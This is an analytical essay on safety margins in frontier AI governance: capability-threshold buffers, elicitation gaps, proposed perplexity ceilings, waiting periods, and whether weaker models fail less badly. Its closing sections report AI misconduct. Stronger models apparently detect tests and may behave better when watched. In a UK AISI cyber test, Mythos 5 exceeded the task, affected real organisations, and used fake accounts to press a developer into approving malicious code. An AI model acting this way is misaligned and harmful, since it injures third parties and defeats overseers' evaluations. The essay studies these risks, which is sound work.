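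Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months, to catch improvements made after the main training. The company aimed for the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. It chose this sixfold buffer because it was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, which let training continue while the tests ran. A model that fell just short of triggering one round of tests could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

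If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test was too cautious, with a buffer of more than sixfold, the company could write a new one and resume training. If the model had already passed the real threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

These rules were unusually specific about when to stop. But effective compute measures what goes into a model, and nobody had a curve relating it to harm, as engineers have for a capacitor's voltage and its failure rate. So nobody could calculate how much less likely a catastrophe would be with a sixfold buffer than with a threefold one.

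### The elicitation gap

A test may also miss some of what a model can do. A model might get a chemistry problem wrong when a tester asks it once, but solve it when it can search the web, work in steps or make ten attempts and keep the best. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what a skilled user could later get it to do.

Anthropic tried to allow for this gap. It treated a model as dangerous if further training and better prompting would make it so for less than 1% of the original training cost. It also planned to test with nearly the best techniques it had. However, people keep inventing new techniques after testing ends, and a thief with a copy of the model could use them too.

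*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed such techniques, including better prompting and tool use, and estimated how much extra training computation would have raised benchmark scores by the same amount. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

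To compare this with the sixfold buffer, suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the tests trigger at 100. A model at 99 units passes as safe. If someone then finds a technique equivalent to five times the compute, the model performs as if it had 495 units, still below 600. But Anthropic could have trained it to nearly 400 units before the next test, and the same technique would then bring it to almost 2,000. Covering both the test interval and one such technique would require a twentyfold buffer. With two such techniques whose effects multiplied, it would have to be a hundredfold.

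The example is pessimistic in some respects. Techniques that the testers already use don't count again, and two techniques may fix the same weakness. The tests every three months might also catch a new technique early. But five was the low end for most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed. The buffer of six was probably too small to cover both the growth between tests and the elicitation gap, so relying on it for both would be double counting, as with the 50% margin on aircraft.

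A fixed multiple also covers less time when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates ordinary progress with a year in which computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last just under ten months. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the same buffer would last about five months.

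### How Anthropic dropped the number

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement that a model be "sufficiently far below" each threshold, because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold trigger for tests but lengthened the time-based interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made its teams test often at the expense of testing well.

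Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the old sixfold buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Some tests also left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but it warned that it might later need numerical predictions.

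Anthropic removed the number, as the committee on missile safety factors did in the 1950s, but it also tightened the policy in one way. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required the company to make a positive case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even if someone stole it and improved it with widely available methods over the following months. If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It did something close to this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger from biological and chemical weapons.

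A rule like this is arguably safer than a sixfold buffer that nobody can measure, but outsiders cannot easily check what "sufficiently far" means. Anthropic itself called the future effects of theft and modification very difficult to estimate.

The table shows how the rules changed. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept the triggers from version 2.0. Version 3.0 (February 2026) was a complete rewrite.

| Version | When Anthropic tests or reports | Buffer below the threshold |
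|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests at every 4× in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6× in effective compute |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Full tests at 4× in effective compute, or after 6 months of other improvements | "Sufficiently far below", with no number |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analysis of significantly more capable or riskier models | None stated |

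The rewrite also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry.

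Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, and says it may pause at other times. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it removes much of the purpose of a buffer. The sixfold margin was meant to give Anthropic room to stop. If a developer may decide to continue, an early warning from its tests adds safety only if the developer makes use of the extra time.

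Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that developers will treat thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below it. But he would prefer developers to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count. NASA's shifting limit for the Shuttle's turbine blades supports his preference.

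### A threshold at a factor of two

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been the hardest to measure. Under its current policy, Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if overall AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. In this second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

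In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This makes some sense, because the company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But under this rule, a slowdown for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips, could hide a large contribution from AI.

By then, Anthropic's models had saturated most of the tests of autonomy, scoring so close to the maximum that the results no longer showed how far away a threshold was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement in its February 2026 risk report rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic acknowledged that month that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like.

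In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. That is a margin of 1.5%, thinner than the 5% that NASA accepted for the Shuttle's seals. The evidence was also open to several interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had probably crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not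 take part in its investigation.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in its current models. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had admitted that it once failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

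Acting on a forecast restores some of the margin, because the company doesn't have to wait for a late measurement. Outsiders cannot tell how much, though. Zinner points out that the filing does not give the size or date of the expected acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

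### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

OpenAI's policy, in the version that METR compared in December 2025, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The High threshold can act as a kind of buffer for the Critical one, since a developer that has already dealt with High risks is better prepared for Critical ones. But the two thresholds describe different abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological threat and helping an expert create a new one, and OpenAI does not say how far apart they are.

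Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need to cause that harm. Its policy also provides for alert thresholds, which are lower scores meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In the first version of the policy, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, an interval as large as Anthropic's buffer.

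Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Measure 4.1 of its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires a developer to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must normally first define measurable levels of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached.

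The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and allow for three sources of error:

- changes in the risk itself, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities
- safeguards that work less well than expected, for example because someone gets around them

This list is better than Anthropic's from 2023, which tied the size of the buffer mainly to the interval between tests. It includes the elicitation gap, and it adds the strength of the safeguards, which the sixfold buffer left out. But the code does not set a size for the margin or a method for calculating one, and no developer appears to have published a figure. Anthropic's current policy has none, although the company deals with some legal requirements in separate documents. A European regulator can therefore only ask a developer to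 explain why its margin is appropriate, whereas an aircraft inspector can check whether a wing carries 1.5 times its limit load.

### Setting thresholds from expected harm

Some researchers want to start from an acceptable level of risk and derive a capability threshold from it, as structural engineers do when they design for a chosen probability of failure. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests using the highest tolerable yearly risk to society to define the fourth of Anthropic's original safety levels. It considers figures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion. The third level would begin at a risk 100 times smaller. These are risks before the developer adds safeguards.

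Suppose a developer decides that a model without safeguards may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe. Suppose also that 100 people a year would seriously try to cause one. The model reaches the limit when it adds 1 in a million to each person's chance of success. The third level would begin at 1 in 100 million, so the developer would have a hundredfold margin, the same factor toxicologists use for food additives.

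The calculation is simple, but its inputs are mostly guesses. If 1,000 people would try instead of the assumed 100, the risk is ten times higher than calculated. The developer would also need to know what score on a biology test corresponds to an extra chance of 1 in a million, which no experiment could measure directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept that risk is harder to estimate reliably than capability. They recommend that developers use a tolerable level of risk to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on those thresholds. Google DeepMind's policy partly resembles this approach, since it defines its first level for biological and similar weapons by the additional expected harm, but it does not quantify that harm.

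The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is deeply pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, objects that policies of this kind imply unwarranted confidence. Two of its researchers, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), give technical reasons in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a test can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but cannot show that it has no more than that or reliably predict what later models will do. Anthropic similarly conceded in its 2023 policy that nobody could yet establish a true upper limit on a model's capabilities.

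If that is right, a developer that estimates its model is a factor of six below a threshold knows only that the gap is no larger than that, and there may be no gap. Tests are still useful, because a developer has good reason to act when its model triggers one, but the absence of a trigger is a much weaker reason to continue.

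## Proposed ceilings on how capable new models may be

A developer can count the computation used to train a model, even though it cannot be sure what the model can do. Lawmakers have therefore tied some rules to training computation, and some researchers want to turn those rules into hard ceilings. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a ceiling on how well a model predicts text, and Anthropic's chief executive proposed a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. These limits would ideally apply to all the leading developers, unlike safety buffers in a single company's policy.

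### Ceilings on computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Both laws allow developers to continue training past the threshold.

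Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has proposed one hard cap on the computation used to train a model and another on the computation used to run it. The second cap matters because a trained model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or if many copies work together.

Better algorithms weaken a cap on training computation. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress. After three years, a developer at the cap can train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. To keep the ceiling at the same level of ability, a regulator would have to cut the cap to a twenty-seventh of its original size. The regulator would need to measure algorithmic progress to know how far to cut, and companies keep that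 progress secret.

Rules based on training computation can also miss improvements that developers make after pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were assuming more pretraining was the path to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer.

### Loss and perplexity

A limit on pretraining loss would at least take account of better pretraining algorithms, because these lower the loss just as more computation does. To measure loss, a developer gives the model text it has never seen, cut into short pieces called tokens. For each token, the developer notes the probability that the model gave it beforehand:

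loss = average of −ln(probability of the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives one token a probability of 80% and the next 20%, the losses are 0.22 and 1.61. They average 0.92, and the perplexity is 2.5, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely options. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, people also call it log-perplexity.

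Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) gives OpenAI's losses for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The company measures them on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.69. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.14, so a small drop in loss evidently goes with a large gain in capability.

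Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the model would be about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. He doesn't know what those abilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects that by then the main methods of checking a model's behaviour will work less well and models will detect more often that they are being tested.

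OpenAI could reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. If the acceleration is real, though, a gap in loss that looked generous in 2024 would now give very little warning.

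### What OpenAI proposed

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, and would then agree on the next limit. As a milestone, he suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down before it answers.

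He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not propose that range as the limit. He left both the limit and the milestone open, and several OpenAI employees stressed soon afterwards that the company was not making a specific proposal.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea in an essay on 30 November. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, each to be passed only with adequate safeguards in place. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which they described as a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no outside body to verify compliance.

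The condition is the best part of the proposal, because it requires the safeguards to get stronger before the models do. The size of the gap is harder to set, because nobody knows the loss at which a model becomes dangerous, whereas an engineer who keeps a crane below its breaking load has some idea of what that load is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A ceiling of 0.72 might leave a wide safety margin or might already allow dangerous models.

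### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, however, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for output that scores well. Kaplan's post compares the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces the figures:

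| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. On a similar index from Epoch AI, a research group, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than both but still scores 12 points below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

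A capability ceiling based on loss would have had little effect in some recent years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If OpenAI had frozen its loss near GPT-4's level in 2023, it would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could still have made most of its other progress.

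In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a ceiling. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued if loss had stayed fixed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

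If that applies to the leading companies, a ceiling on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and his figure may well overstate how much the ceiling would slow progress. His models come from a period when developers could improve pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Under a ceiling, developers would put far more money and staff into whatever it did not restrict.

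Kaplan warns that relying more heavily on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", because a model trained this way can learn to get high scores in ways its developers never wanted. The Shuttle's leak test had a similar problem. NASA raised the test pressure to be sure the O-rings sealed, and the higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the time under a ceiling to find better ways to train.

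### Gaming the number

Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z.

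A developer could cheat less obviously. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the developer trains its model to give each of these tokens a probability of one in a million. Each would have a loss of 13.8, raising the average by about 0.07. A model with a true loss of 0.69, which is in the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would then have a measured loss of 0.76.

Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think competent auditors would notice a developer hiding a model's capabilities so crudely. The auditors could read the training code, or train the model a little further to bring out what was hidden. A company that changed its training objective for reasons that might be legitimate would be harder to judge.

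Honest companies can also report losses that aren't comparable. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), David Manheim, a policy researcher, points out that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 750, a company that cuts the document into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 0.75 per token, while one that cuts it into 1,500 reports 0.50. The second company then appears to have gone far past a ceiling set at a loss of 0.70, although its model is no better than the first.

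This is easy to correct by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov's study made a similar correction. OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that the adjustment was not hard, but part of Manheim's complaint is that a rival shouldn't have to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair. The companies also measure loss on different private code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare only the slopes of their curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

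A ceiling would also let developers keep discovering better algorithms that they are not yet allowed to use in a large model. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If the limit rises or a company breaks the agreement, the company can apply everything it has learned at once and quickly make up much of the lost ground. They still support a ceiling, because it would gain some time and other rules could follow, but they would much prefer one that also restricted research on algorithms.

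Kaplan would rather combine several measures. According to oaoage, these include a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Combining them would make it harder to satisfy the rule by shifting effort elsewhere, but the companies, which haven't yet agreed on a single limit, would have to agree on several.

### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he proposed a law under which a significantly more capable model could not help improve later models until a waiting period had passed. He suggested an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment that it may extend.

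In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from a model it cannot stop. Even if all progress halted during each 14-day wait, the company would gain 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

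Progress would continue, though, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the previous model lets them work at 1.8 times their normal speed and the new one at twice. In a 60-day wait, they complete 108 days' worth of ordinary work instead of 120. They can make up the 12-day shortfall in six days with the new model, so the 60-day wait sets them back by only six days.

Small setbacks can still add up over many generations. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide an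 extra year or two.

Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei calls this "very substantial" for an industry in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which probably explains much of the difference.

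Some researchers have proposed directly restricting the research that makes models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting this research to 15% of each company's computation, with independent auditors checking how the company uses its computers. In their sample accounts, a company uses 64% of its computation for this research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI self-improvement, by a year.

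| Restriction | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computation for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project or from a model it supplied, so the same mistake could affect all of them. They also measure delays to different events. Still, they differ enough to suggest that slowing everyday research matters much more than postponing a single large training run.

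In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss a much longer wait, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Ideally, they would regulate the risk itself, and they give the example of limiting each company to 1% existential risk per month. That limit would allow a single company to pose a risk of more than 11% over a year. By comparison, IAPS considered limits on the yearly risk to society of 1 in 10,000 and below.

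### Whether a delay is a safety margin

A delay creates a safety margin only if somebody uses the time to strengthen the safeguards. Otherwise, the company trains the same model when the delay ends. If Exelon had waited a year before raising the power at Quad Cities, the old steam dryers would still have cracked. The plant gained a margin when Exelon fitted stronger dryers.

By this test, the six-week postponement may well add some margin. Anthropic is using it to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model pursues the goals its developers intend. Amodei reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). More than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who moved earlier. The number of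 fixes is a poor measure of how much safer the company is, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

Anthropic will extend the postponement if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. This condition is somewhat like Pachocki's milestone, though Anthropic will judge for itself whether its progress is sufficient. The 14-day wait has no such condition, so if thorough tests still take weeks, researchers could be using a new model to build its successor before testers have finished testing it.

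Regulation 157 links speed to sensor range, which is a good standard for Häggström's driver. Slowing from 90 to 85 km/h is enough if the driver can see far enough ahead to stop from 85, but useless if fog hides everything beyond the bonnet. Amodei and Häggström disagree mostly about how far ahead AI developers can see the risks.

### Whether rivals gain from restraint

A company that holds back may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Anthropic had already given a similar reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause.

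If the estimates are right, Anthropic's postponement sets the company back six weeks in a race where the leaders are a few months apart, but delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Each company would lose much less of its position if the limit applied to everyone, and Amodei wants the longer wait to be law.

Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid it, so a company should not wait for its competitors. This is persuasive if the danger comes mainly from the company's own models. But if a less careful rival would build the same thing a few months later, a company that stops alone delays the danger only slightly, unless it persuades others to stop. Amodei also relies on persuasion, since he thinks Anthropic's good practices push other companies to copy them, especially when Anthropic is in the lead.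 Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that staying in the lead also pushes the others to race.

The argument about China is harder to settle. Amodei believes a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Unlike Amodei, he concludes that the United States should pause research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

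American restraint might slow China as well. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This depends on which limit the Americans choose. Under a ceiling on loss alone, American companies would keep improving their algorithms without using them in their largest models, and anyone who stole those algorithms could ignore the ceiling. A cap on capabilities research would leave much less to steal.

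## Whether less capable models fail less often and less badly

A ceiling on capability makes AI safer only if weaker models fail less often than stronger ones, or do less harm when they fail. Take a company that asks an AI agent to remove duplicate customers from a database. The agent might delete a real customer by mistake. It might also act against its instructions, for example by switching off a backup that slows it down. The damage depends partly on what else the agent is capable of, such as breaking into other systems. A weaker model could easily make more mistakes and still do less damage overall:

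expected harm = number of tasks × chance of failure per task × average harm per failure

If a weaker model fails four times as often as a stronger one, using it reduces expected harm only if its average failure does less than a quarter as much damage. The evidence is fairly good on mistakes, mixed on disobedience, and mostly expert judgement on harm.

### Mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts:

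error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures follow no pattern.

One experiment tested the effect of size using Qwen3, a family of downloadable models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias (consistent error) shrank faster than variance (scattered error), so the remaining errors were more scattered, although this trend was noisy.

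A larger model can be more incoherent than a smaller one, meaning that variance makes up a larger share of its error, and still be more reliable. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a large one has an error of 0.12, with 0.05 from bias and 0.07 from variance. The large model's incoherence is 58% and the small one's is 25%, but the large model has less of both kinds of error.

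Averaging repeated answers also removes less of the small model's error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. In the example, averaging ten answers would cut the large model's error by more than half, to 0.057, but the small model's only to 0.31. Averaging helps agents less, because they often can't undo an action and try again.

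Using a smaller model is a poor way to reduce erratic behaviour, because reasoning length affected incoherence more consistently than model size did. Every model family became more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning, and Qwen3 models of all sizes were about equally incoherent at a given reasoning length. Even on a single question, attempts with longer reasoning varied more, though they were about as accurate.

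Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their main tests had clear right answers, and they believe the training goals in those tests were close to the intended ones. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. Kaplan has a similar worry about reinforcement learning, and this experiment does little to settle it.

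### Misbehaviour

Anthropic uses an automated audit to test how its models behave. One AI model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and another scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. For bad behaviour, lower scores are better. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.05 for cooperating with misuse.

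Anthropic's weaker models have not consistently behaved better or worse than its stronger ones. Its model classes, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Mythos. The 2025 *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports that Haiku 4.5 compared favourably on many measures with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. But when Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it did worse than recent Opus and Mythos models. Opus 5 then scored better than both Sonnet 5, from a smaller class, and Mythos 5, from a larger one.

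Much of this probably reflects improvements in training, since Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 were both newer than the models they beat. Newer training is a less likely explanation for Sonnet 5's result, because the larger models that beat it were released before it. That result is some evidence that weaker models behave worse, but it is a single case, and Anthropic may have trained the model classes differently. To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train several sizes by the same method and audit them all.

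Anthropic tested its models for favouritism by checking whether they rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias and Sonnet 4.6 a somewhat smaller one, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of the Mythos Preview report. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the difference in ratings was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 belong to the same generation, so size may well explain the gap between them. This bias matters because developers use models to check the work of other models.

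The audits may also understate misbehaviour more for stronger models than for weaker ones, if stronger models recognise tests more often. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that suppressing the model's internal signs of knowing it was in a test modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Mythos Preview showed about 30% more awareness of being tested than Opus 4.6, although this came more from how it phrased refusals than from changes in its reasoning.

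### Harm

According to *Section 4a*, a further summary of the same report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin" but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The model misbehaved less often but could do more damage when it did. Sonnet 5 followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. It behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates its alignment risk as higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low.

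A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows the kind of damage a capable model can do. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that it was a test.

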